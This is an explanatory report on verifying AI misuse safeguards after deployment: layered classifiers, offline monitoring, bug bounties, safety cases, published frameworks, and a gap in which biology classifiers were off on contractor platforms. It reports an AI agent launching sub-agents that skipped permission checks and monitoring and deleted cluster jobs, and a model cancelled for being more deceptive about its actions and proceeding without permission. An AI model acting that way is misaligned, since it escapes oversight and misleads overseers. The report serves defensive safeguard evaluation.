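# Verifying that AI safeguards work after launch: monitoring, testing, and checks and balances

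## What safeguards, monitoring, and checks and balances are

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful behaviour or harmful use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Companies that run large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use several safeguards for each model, including some that stop a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring means searching a system's activity for signs of trouble, either as it happens or afterwards. Checks and balances are arrangements among people that prevent any single team from doing all three of the following jobs: building a safeguard, judging it and deciding that it is good enough to launch.

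Developers test their safeguards before a release and publish many of the results, but it is much harder to find out how well the safeguards work in the months afterward. A company's filter could pass every test in spring and be missing from one of its products by autumn, and the spring results would not reveal the change. The company's engineers and executives need to know when this happens, and so do customers, researchers and regulators, who mostly see what the company chooses to show them.

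### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, how laboratories grow a live virus for a vaccine. The question could be innocent, because makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) points out. But someone planning a weapon might ask it in the same words.

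The earliest protection is refusal training, which is built into the model itself. Developers show the model examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining them. If the virus question looks dangerous enough, the model refuses to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place, and that a few dozen harmful examples in later training can undo it. Users can also try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of a planned series on its models' risks and safeguards, that anyone can find jailbreaks that defeat refusal training alone on most current models.

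Developers add classifiers, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless and may block the harmful ones immediately. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how Anthropic builds them. Staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, permissible but close to harmful, and clearly permissible. They then generate artificial prompts and answers for each category and train language models on these examples to block harmful exchanges and let the rest through.

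When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms. Some weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Virology stayed blocked, so Opus 5 would most likely still answer the vaccine question.

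That 85% figure refers to false alarms. The rewrite was meant to raise precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. Anthropic is less specific about recall, the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier catches, saying only that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content. Readers need both numbers to tell whether a change made the classifier better or merely more lenient, because a developer can always cut false alarms by letting more through.

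Access controls decide which users may reach which capabilities. They include exemptions, which deliberately let certain users or traffic bypass a safeguard such as a classifier. A virologist at a vetted vaccine maker might hold one. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological classifiers. A few hundred users elsewhere also had exemptions, in addition to government customers on classified networks. Since November 2025 Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individuals rather than to the whole organisation. OpenAI similarly reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models for trusted defenders. These arrangements are sensible, but they require someone to keep an accurate list of who can bypass the safeguards.

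Offline monitoring is the review of recorded activity after it has happened, so it cannot take back an answer the user already has. But it has more time than a real-time classifier, which has to keep up with the conversation without using too much computing power. An offline monitor can use more computing power on each exchange and look for patterns across many of them. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a technique that condenses single interactions into summaries and then analyses the summaries for each account. One question about vaccine viruses means very little, but a long series of them from an account with no visible reason to ask might be cause for concern.

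In May 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring an important backstop to its biological classifiers. Nine months later it had "de-emphasized" the measure there because the results were not actionable enough to make it a priority. Anyone still relying on the 2025 description would then have overestimated Claude's protection against biological misuse. Later in 2026, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had expanded offline monitoring of the AI agents its own staff use.

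If the pattern of activity on an account suggests misuse, staff can act against the account itself, from issuing warnings to terminating it. They can also block fraudulent sign-ups.

Two more layers look for what the others let through, without acting on the user's request themselves. One is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a way in which a safeguard fails. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many questions, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. They all work on the same eight harmful biology questions, so the results can be compared over time, but they are weak evidence about other dangerous topics.

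Threat intelligence is research into who attackers are, what they try and what they trade. Anthropic hires firms to search public and hidden parts of the internet for jailbreaks on sale and for leaked access keys, especially keys from organisations that hold exemptions. Its own investigators look for abuse on the platform. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the company describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse, and says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

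Security engineers call this stacking of layers defence in depth. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that if one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. If a classifier and a monitoring system each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both depend on the same setting, an error in that setting can disable both and let every harmful request through. This is a good reason to test layers together as well as separately, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that combined tests can expose weaknesses in parts that work correctly on their own.

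### Who gets to judge

An engineer who has spent a year on a classifier is badly placed to judge whether it works. Companies have the same problem. The Forum observes that internal testers know the system best but may have blind spots because of their organisation's biases.

Checks and balances usually divide power over safeguards among different people. The people who build a safeguard should not be the only ones who test it. Someone other than the builders and testers should be able to halt a release. People outside the company, who lose nothing if a launch is delayed, should be able to check what the company says about its safeguards, tests, and release decisions.

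Existing arrangements provide partial checks and balances. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. By November 2026, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before public release, and it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable). But the leaders who can overrule the advisory group also answer for the company's revenue, so the process depends heavily on how willing the board committee is to intervene.

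Anthropic separated the roles more visibly in a trial run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might act against it. Two other people reviewed the work internally, and METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, also reviewed it. METR (2026) later reviewed a section of the February 2026 risk report. It published two versions of that review, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. This small step lets the public see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. However, the section concerned automated research, so METR's opinion did not extend to the biological classifiers.

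Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, can now require an external audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and require corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Lena doubts that access is enough, because developers still partly define what "safe" means and need not disclose decisions such as when to stop testing.

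### A good design and a good year

Financial and security auditors use the word "control" for a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that large payments need two signatures. They distinguish between whether a control would work if everyone followed it and whether everyone did follow it all year. This distinction closely fits the problem of verifying AI safeguards after launch.

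SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports show the difference most clearly. A business that stores its customers' data with a cloud company cannot inspect the company's facilities itself, so it asks for a report in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the company's controls. A Type 1 report describes the controls as of a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), which Blanco and Best attached to a written statement for the US Department of Labor, lists the contents of a Type 2 report. These are a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls suited their purpose and operated effectively throughout the period, the auditor's opinion on that assertion, and the auditor's tests and their results.

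The tests can be mundane. In a Cloud Security Alliance example, an auditor takes a sample of the employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access and documented it. A written policy of revoking access is evidence of the safeguard's design, but the auditor needs the sample as evidence that it operates.

Whether the classifier would catch a dangerous version of the vaccine question depends on its design, and testers can settle much of that before launch by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the safeguard fail. An auditor could check its operation, such as whether it processed every such request in every product between March and September, by sampling the requests that the company served in those months and looking for a classifier verdict on each. The sample would have to come from billing or server records, because the classifier's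 own log lists only the requests that reached it.

The comparison with SOC 2 has limits. An auditor can check whether a former employee still has access, but checking that a classifier ran without interruption doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of attack. The auditor also tests the controls that the company describes, so a system missing from the description may go untested.

### Why a launch test goes out of date

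AI models change. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cybersecurity ability it calls Critical. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can use the right tools to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so the company significantly strengthened its protections. Good results for the previous model's safeguards would have been poor evidence about Astra. A single model can also be released in more than one configuration, as Anthropic (2026) did with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

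Safeguards change even faster. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic's bug bounties covered three generations of biological classifier in live use. Some changes make a classifier more robust, while others make it cheaper to run. The company says it generally holds a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. That is the right practice, but it leaves open who decides whether a change is significant.

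The conditions around the model also change after launch. A safeguard that worked at launch can weaken as attackers find new ways past it, and users bring purposes that nobody tested. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) observe that an AI system may perform differently in a new context or when connected to another tool, such as a web browser. They compare the monitoring they want with the US Food and Drug Administration's tracking of medicines after sale. The comparison may understate the difficulty, because a pill on the market keeps the same formula. New products also add new routes to the model, and a filter on one route does not protect the others. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

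A launch test may also have been too easy when it was run. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can gradually change the context over a long conversation.

### Three ways to fail

A safeguard can fail because it is not running, because it runs but misses the harm, or because it detects the harm and nobody acts. It makes sense to check for these failures in that order, because there is no point in measuring a classifier's recall if it is switched off, or in speeding up the response to its alerts if it doesn't raise any.

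A safeguard that isn't running is often the hardest failure to notice, because a classifier that is off raises no alarms, and neither does a working one in a quiet week. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. Safeguards can also be missing from models used inside the companies. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that developers have many times not deployed their internal safeguards. Anthropic ranks an outage that lets harmful answers through as worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak is available, which seems right because an attacker needs no skill during an outage.

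Most safety research addresses failures in which a safeguard runs but misses something harmful. For example, the classifier receives a dangerous version of the vaccine question, labels it harmless and lets the answer go out. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that "no classifier is perfect", and its bounty hunters had by then found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Every classifier misses some harmful cases, and the rate is hard to learn in real traffic because nobody has labelled those cases in advance.

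The last failure is more a human problem than a software one. A monitor may flag an account, but the alert goes to a queue that no one reads or to someone without the authority to suspend the customer. Fixes can also be slow, which leaves a known vulnerability open in the meantime. In May 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks. In February 2026 it reported that it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks found by its bounty program and outside testers, but that the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped.

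## Stating what each safeguard must do and what would count as failure

Someone has to write down what a safeguard is supposed to do before anyone can call a missed request or a slow repair a failure. The claim "Our filter blocks dangerous biology requests" is too vague for any test result to contradict. If a tester gets a worrying answer past the filter, the company can reply that the answer wasn't really dangerous, or that no ordinary attacker has the tester's skill. To check the claim, an engineer or an outsider has to know whom the filter should stop, how well, where it applies, and when the claim expires.

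### Rewriting one claim

Stating what a safeguard must do starts with specifying the threat. A filter that stops a bored teenager from getting help with a virus may be useless against a state laboratory. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) plans for a "novice", someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. If the company borrows that definition, its claim becomes "our filter stops novices from getting the model's help in growing a dangerous virus". That claim is less impressive than the original and doesn't cover trained virologists.

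"Stops" needs a number. A threshold in hours of work accounts for repeated attempts, which a success rate such as "fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed" does not. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The company could instead claim that testers who are more skilled than a novice and have a strong financial incentive need at least 40 hours on average for each answer they extract to questions on a fixed list. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a filter might easily meet the 40-hour threshold by blocking every message containing the word "virus".

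The company also has to say which access routes the claim covers. Customers may reach the model through the company's own app or another firm's cloud, while staff and contractors use internal tools. "Our products" is too vague for an auditor to check. If the company lists the covered routes and the exempt accounts, the auditor can compare those lists with server records.

The last addition is an expiry condition, which can be a date or an event. With all four parts in place, the claim might read:

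> A novice needs at least 40 hours of work to get each answer that helps them grow a dangerous virus. This applies to every listed route to the model, except for accounts on the exemption list. The filter blocks fewer than 1 in 200 ordinary biology questions. This claim lapses on 31 March, or sooner if the company changes the model, retrains the filter, opens a new route or learns of a universal jailbreak.

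The claim can now be proved wrong. It is false if testers average 12 hours per answer, or if an engineer finds a listed route with no filter on it, even if no attacker ever noticed. Retraining the filter doesn't refute the claim, but the company has to test again before repeating it.

### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a fuller procedure for developers. It draws on the Institute's experience as a government body that tests advanced AI models, including their safeguards.

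The first step is to state the requirement. Developers can start from rules they already have. For example, a usage policy might forbid users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The Institute would have the developer rewrite this to say that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" carry out such attacks. Under the new wording, an attack means that the developer has failed to meet the requirement, not just that a user has broken a rule. The Institute also wants the developer to name the attackers it expects and state its assumptions.

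Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. The Institute sorts them by purpose. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop someone who already has access from eliciting harmful behaviour. Access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. A bug bounty would be one example of the last kind, provided that someone fixes the flaws people report. The procedure does not cover protection against model theft.

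The third step is to gather evidence, for example by red-teaming the whole system and its parts, testing on existing datasets and running automated attacks. The Institute considers it important to involve outsiders, who can produce evidence themselves or assess the developer's.

The fourth step is a plan for regularly reassessing the safeguards after deployment, when new jailbreaks may appear. In the fifth step, the developer then decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify saying that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. A company with excellent launch results but no plan for retesting has not finished the fourth step, so under the Institute's procedure it is not ready to make that decision. In the virus example, the plan would need at least an interval between tests, a list of events that trigger an early test, and the name of someone who must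 act on the result.

The Institute recommends asking relevant third parties to criticise the written justification, and it sees value in publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of concrete questions for developers, based on its advice. Following the advice is voluntary, and developers still make the final judgement about their own evidence, but anyone reading a developer's template could at least see which questions it had left unanswered.

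### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

A threshold of 40 hours is useful only if that much work deters attackers. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measurements of a safeguard should guide a launch decision and what values they should reach. As an answer, it proposes the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a collaboration between Institute staff and researchers from Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

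In the example, an imaginary developer has its experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Testers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent.

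The developer simulates account bans by telling testers when they would have been banned and adding time to their score. Real bans would force testers to spend time opening new accounts, so they would find fewer jailbreaks. Another team measures how much time to add for each ban by trying to get past the identity checks on new accounts. The developer then combines the curves into a single estimate of the effort an attacker would need for any number of requests.

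The second half of the method converts effort into harm. Clymer and colleagues define the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*. The developer works out *R* for a world with the protected assistant and again for a world with no assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds, and it has to stay below a threshold that the developer chose in advance.

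In this calculation, safeguards work by delaying attackers. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests. With an unprotected model, he could make five requests a day and finish on day 20. If getting past the safeguards 100 times takes another 60 days, he reaches the same chance of success on day 80. If 40 of every 100 attackers would persist for 20 days but only two would persist for 80, the safeguards cut the number who get that far from 40 to two, even though an attacker who persists can still get every answer.

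The model makes six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but believe a developer can make all six err on the side of caution. The most important is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant that spotted a fatal mistake in an attacker's plan might do more than save him time. The model also assumes that attackers ask a protected assistant the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one, that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day, and that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Finally, it treats attempts as independent and spreads a fixed number of them evenly over the year.

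The argument depends just as much on the testers and the requests used in the test. The testers must be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with similar resources and a strong incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying testers large sums for successful evasion and ensuring they hold no shares in the company. The requests must also represent what real attackers would ask, which is harder when there are many routes to the same harm.

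The developer must keep updating the risk estimate after launch. In the example, the developer follows three policies. It launches the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. After launch, it continues testing, possibly through a bug bounty, and lets testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as attackers would. If the estimate starts rising towards the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

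Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough by simulating a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to do the work, so a one-month deadline would be safe. They assume that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which is optimistic, since a famous jailbreak might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. They also assume that the developer can meet its deadline. Anthropic's repairs to its biological classifiers took longer than the company had hoped, so it makes sense for a developer to rehearse its response before launch, as Clymer and colleagues advise. They accept that a month is too slow for harms that an attacker could cause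 within days, and they leave that problem open.

One of the main claims in the safety case is that the safeguards "will be kept in place" for as long as the model is deployed. The example supports this with the developer's own procedures and the judgement that nobody outside the company seems both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. This is the weakest part of the argument. Classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms for most of a year because of a failure inside the company, with no attacker involved, and a safety case of this kind would have shown a low risk throughout. A developer who adopts the method should add direct evidence that the safeguards are running.

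The paper describes the uplift calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right, mainly because writing down a model makes the guesses explicit. A critic who thinks attackers are more patient than the developer assumes can change *f(t)* and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### What companies have committed to

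Few companies have published anything so definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a research organisation, examined twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

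Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting competitors' commitments.

Two of the paper's terms are useful for judging safeguards. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model has become, such as its score on a test of biological knowledge. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. The two should be paired, so that if a model reaches a given level of danger, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level of strength. Most companies had at least a verbal description of dangerous capability, but their control indicators were much weaker. The table gives the highest scores among the twelve companies on the criteria for safeguards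 against misuse.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| A target for safeguards, in words | 75% | OpenAI |
| A target for safeguards, in numbers | 10% or less | None scored higher |
| A precise definition of the safeguards | 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Google DeepMind |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the target | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon |
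| Outside verification that they do | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |

For the numerical row, Stelling and colleagues looked for a figure such as "jailbreak success rate must be below 1%" and found none in any of the twelve frameworks. Even that limit would have been a modest commitment, because repeated attempts quickly raise the chance that one succeeds. OpenAI received its 75% for describing separate aims for resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use and restricting access to trusted users. Meta, which promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, received 10%.

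Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI had a similar clause. This reasoning is coherent for a single company, but if every developer adopts it, they can all lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

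These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A developer could keep strict thresholds private, or break the promises it publishes. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report of test results that its framework had led readers to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy they scored.

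A framework's wording has legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating their own. A prosecutor could show fairly easily that a company had missed a numerical target, but would find it much harder to show that the company had failed to keep risks "sufficiently minimized", the phrase in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Punishing companies only for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

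### The case for leaving tests open

Developers expect the right tests to change, which is a serious reason to avoid fixed protocols. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that the company's approach will continue to evolve and that it will update the document as its processes and the regulations change. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity. A company that commits in January to a particular jailbreak test may find by June that the test no longer resembles what attackers do, and then it must either keep spending effort on the test or break its commitment.

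A detailed protocol could help attackers prepare, and the AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and need not be shared with everyone involved.

Stelling and colleagues grant that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but they argue that it leaves outsiders unable to judge a company's plans before the danger arrives or to tell afterwards whether the company kept its commitments. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, readers can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

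The reply is stronger, because uncertainty about next year's test is no reason to withhold this year's threshold. A company can publish the level of protection it requires today, with a date and a version number, and publicly revise it when the test becomes outdated. It can still keep the test questions secret, as examiners do. The scientific argument justifies modest claims and short expiry dates, but not a phrase like "sufficiently minimized", which no test result can contradict.

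### OpenAI's safety cases

According to OpenAI's account of November 2026, the safety reviews it requires before staff use and before public release cover the safeguards as well as the model. The standard is whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI requires two kinds of tests before staff can use a model outside an isolated environment. These cover the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour. Some of the tests check for particular failures, such as slipping past security restrictions, and others replay records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI also uses the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons for staff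 as for the public. Before public release, a model must undergo further evaluations, OpenAI must publish a report of the results, and outsiders must test the most capable models.

The September guidelines on training add rules about people. In them, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The blogger thezvi lists the main headings in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, including approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, a place for recorded dissent, an account of the remaining risk and the ability to pause. He calls it a good aspirational list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also objects to the definition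 of failure, and wants OpenAI to count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. His definition is better for anyone checking safeguards, because counting only successful breaches would hide how often the last safeguard was all that stopped one.

The reviews can stop a release. In September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. But the cancellation doesn't show whether Astra fell below a fixed standard or only did worse than the previous model. If the decision rested on that comparison, a series of models could all pass as long as each was no worse than the last, however poor the first one was.

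The November account also does not state what result would make a safety case fail, or how long an approved one remains valid after OpenAI changes a classifier. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so a reader cannot tell whether the group saw any particular one. Transluce, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November, will receive safety-case documentation, but thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Transluce may not share results about internal-only models with the public.

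On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested basing common benchmarks partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. In Stelling and colleagues' terms, perplexity is a risk indicator. It could help developers agree on when a model has become capable enough to need better monitoring, but they would still need a control indicator to decide whether the monitoring was good enough.

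## Checking that safeguards are switched on everywhere

A filter gives no protection on a route where it isn't running, even if it takes 40 hours to beat. To check that it runs everywhere, staff list every route and every exemption, compare the traffic on each route with the safeguard's own records, and send harmless test inputs that the safeguard must catch. Anthropic learned in 2026 that a gap can last a long time when no such check catches it.

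### The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms

Contractors vetted by outside vendors rate Anthropic's models on the company's human feedback platforms. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover any traffic on these platforms from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that period and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

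The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that was also applied to the contractors' traffic. It turned off both blocking and logging, so any exchange that the classifiers should have flagged left no record and never reached a reviewer.

A setting like this can be useful, since staff who work on a model may need to see how it behaves without its filters. The mistake was to extend it to 50,000 outsiders. Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even low-level malicious actors. It added in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

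In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. But Anthropic had not vetted the contractors, who outnumbered the users with known exemptions by nearly five to one, excluding government customers.

Anthropic discovered the gap some time after publishing the February report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Neither The Next Web nor the ai.rud.is security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports who noticed it or how. An outside tip in April was about a separate incident, in which contractors had obtained an API key (a code that gives software access to a model).

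Anthropic had no log to consult, so it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It prompted another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message that people had sent during the eleven months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

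This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, provided that Sonnet 5 recognised most of the harmful requests. It is weaker evidence about red-teamers, because someone who took the job to ask dangerous questions would have left transcripts that looked like everyone else's, and staff read only a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If one of the 378 came from such a person, there was about an 8% chance that staff read it.

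Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic reasons that a would-be weapon maker needs repeated help over weeks. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help is more dangerous but thinks a single conversation could also matter a great deal, because an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems that one good answer could solve. He's right that a conversation's length is a poor measure of its danger, so the manual reading is the stronger part of Anthropic's evidence.

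The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier rating. In February, it had called the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, it raised its assessment of the February risk to low, writing that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The rating changed because the company had used an incomplete list of the places where people could reach the February models, not because the models or their classifiers were different.

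Anthropic also concluded that there is now an increased likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is sound, because taking eleven months to notice a missing safeguard shows that the company is poor at detecting such failures, and it could have missed other gaps for the same reason. The August report contains a second example. Anthropic had filters to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data, and thezvi quotes the company's admission that the filters were misconfigured for several model generations "without anyone noticing". He worries about how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply. If someone told him they had got around Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had no classifiers, rather than a jailbreak.

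### Listing the routes and the exemptions

To find other gaps of this kind, a company needs a complete list with one entry for each path that a request can take to the model. On the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out non-binding plans in October 2024 that included a "comprehensive software inventory", compiled by automated scanning, and central storage for the main security logs. Those are useful defences against theft and tampering, but a software inventory lists programs, so it could show a classifier as installed and up to date while a setting kept it from running on some of the traffic.

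It is better to compile the list of routes to the model from server records than by asking product managers, who will name only the products they sell. Every request, whether from a paying customer or a contractor, uses computing time on a machine that runs the model. An engineer can group a month of server records by the account or program that sent each request, then find someone responsible for each group. Any group that nobody recognises needs investigating first.

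At most companies the list will include public apps, the API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the model), staff tools, contractor platforms and evaluations. Large routes may need to be split, because a safeguard can work in one part of a product and fail in another. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it used a second model to paraphrase some of Fable 5's visible reasoning, to stop competitors from copying the model by training on that reasoning. According to ai.rud.is, a bug made this defence less effective on one route for a few days.

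Staff tools are easy to leave out because companies trust their staff. In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and also ran without monitoring. People found out when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

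Those old instructions worked as an exemption, although probably nobody had thought of them as one. An inventory of exemptions should therefore include every setting, script or account type that lets traffic avoid a safeguard, as well as the permissions that someone formally granted. Each entry needs:

- an owner, meaning a named person who must justify the exemption or end it
- the users it covers and roughly how many there should be
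- the protection that replaces the missing safeguard
- an expiry date, after which the safeguard comes back on by itself

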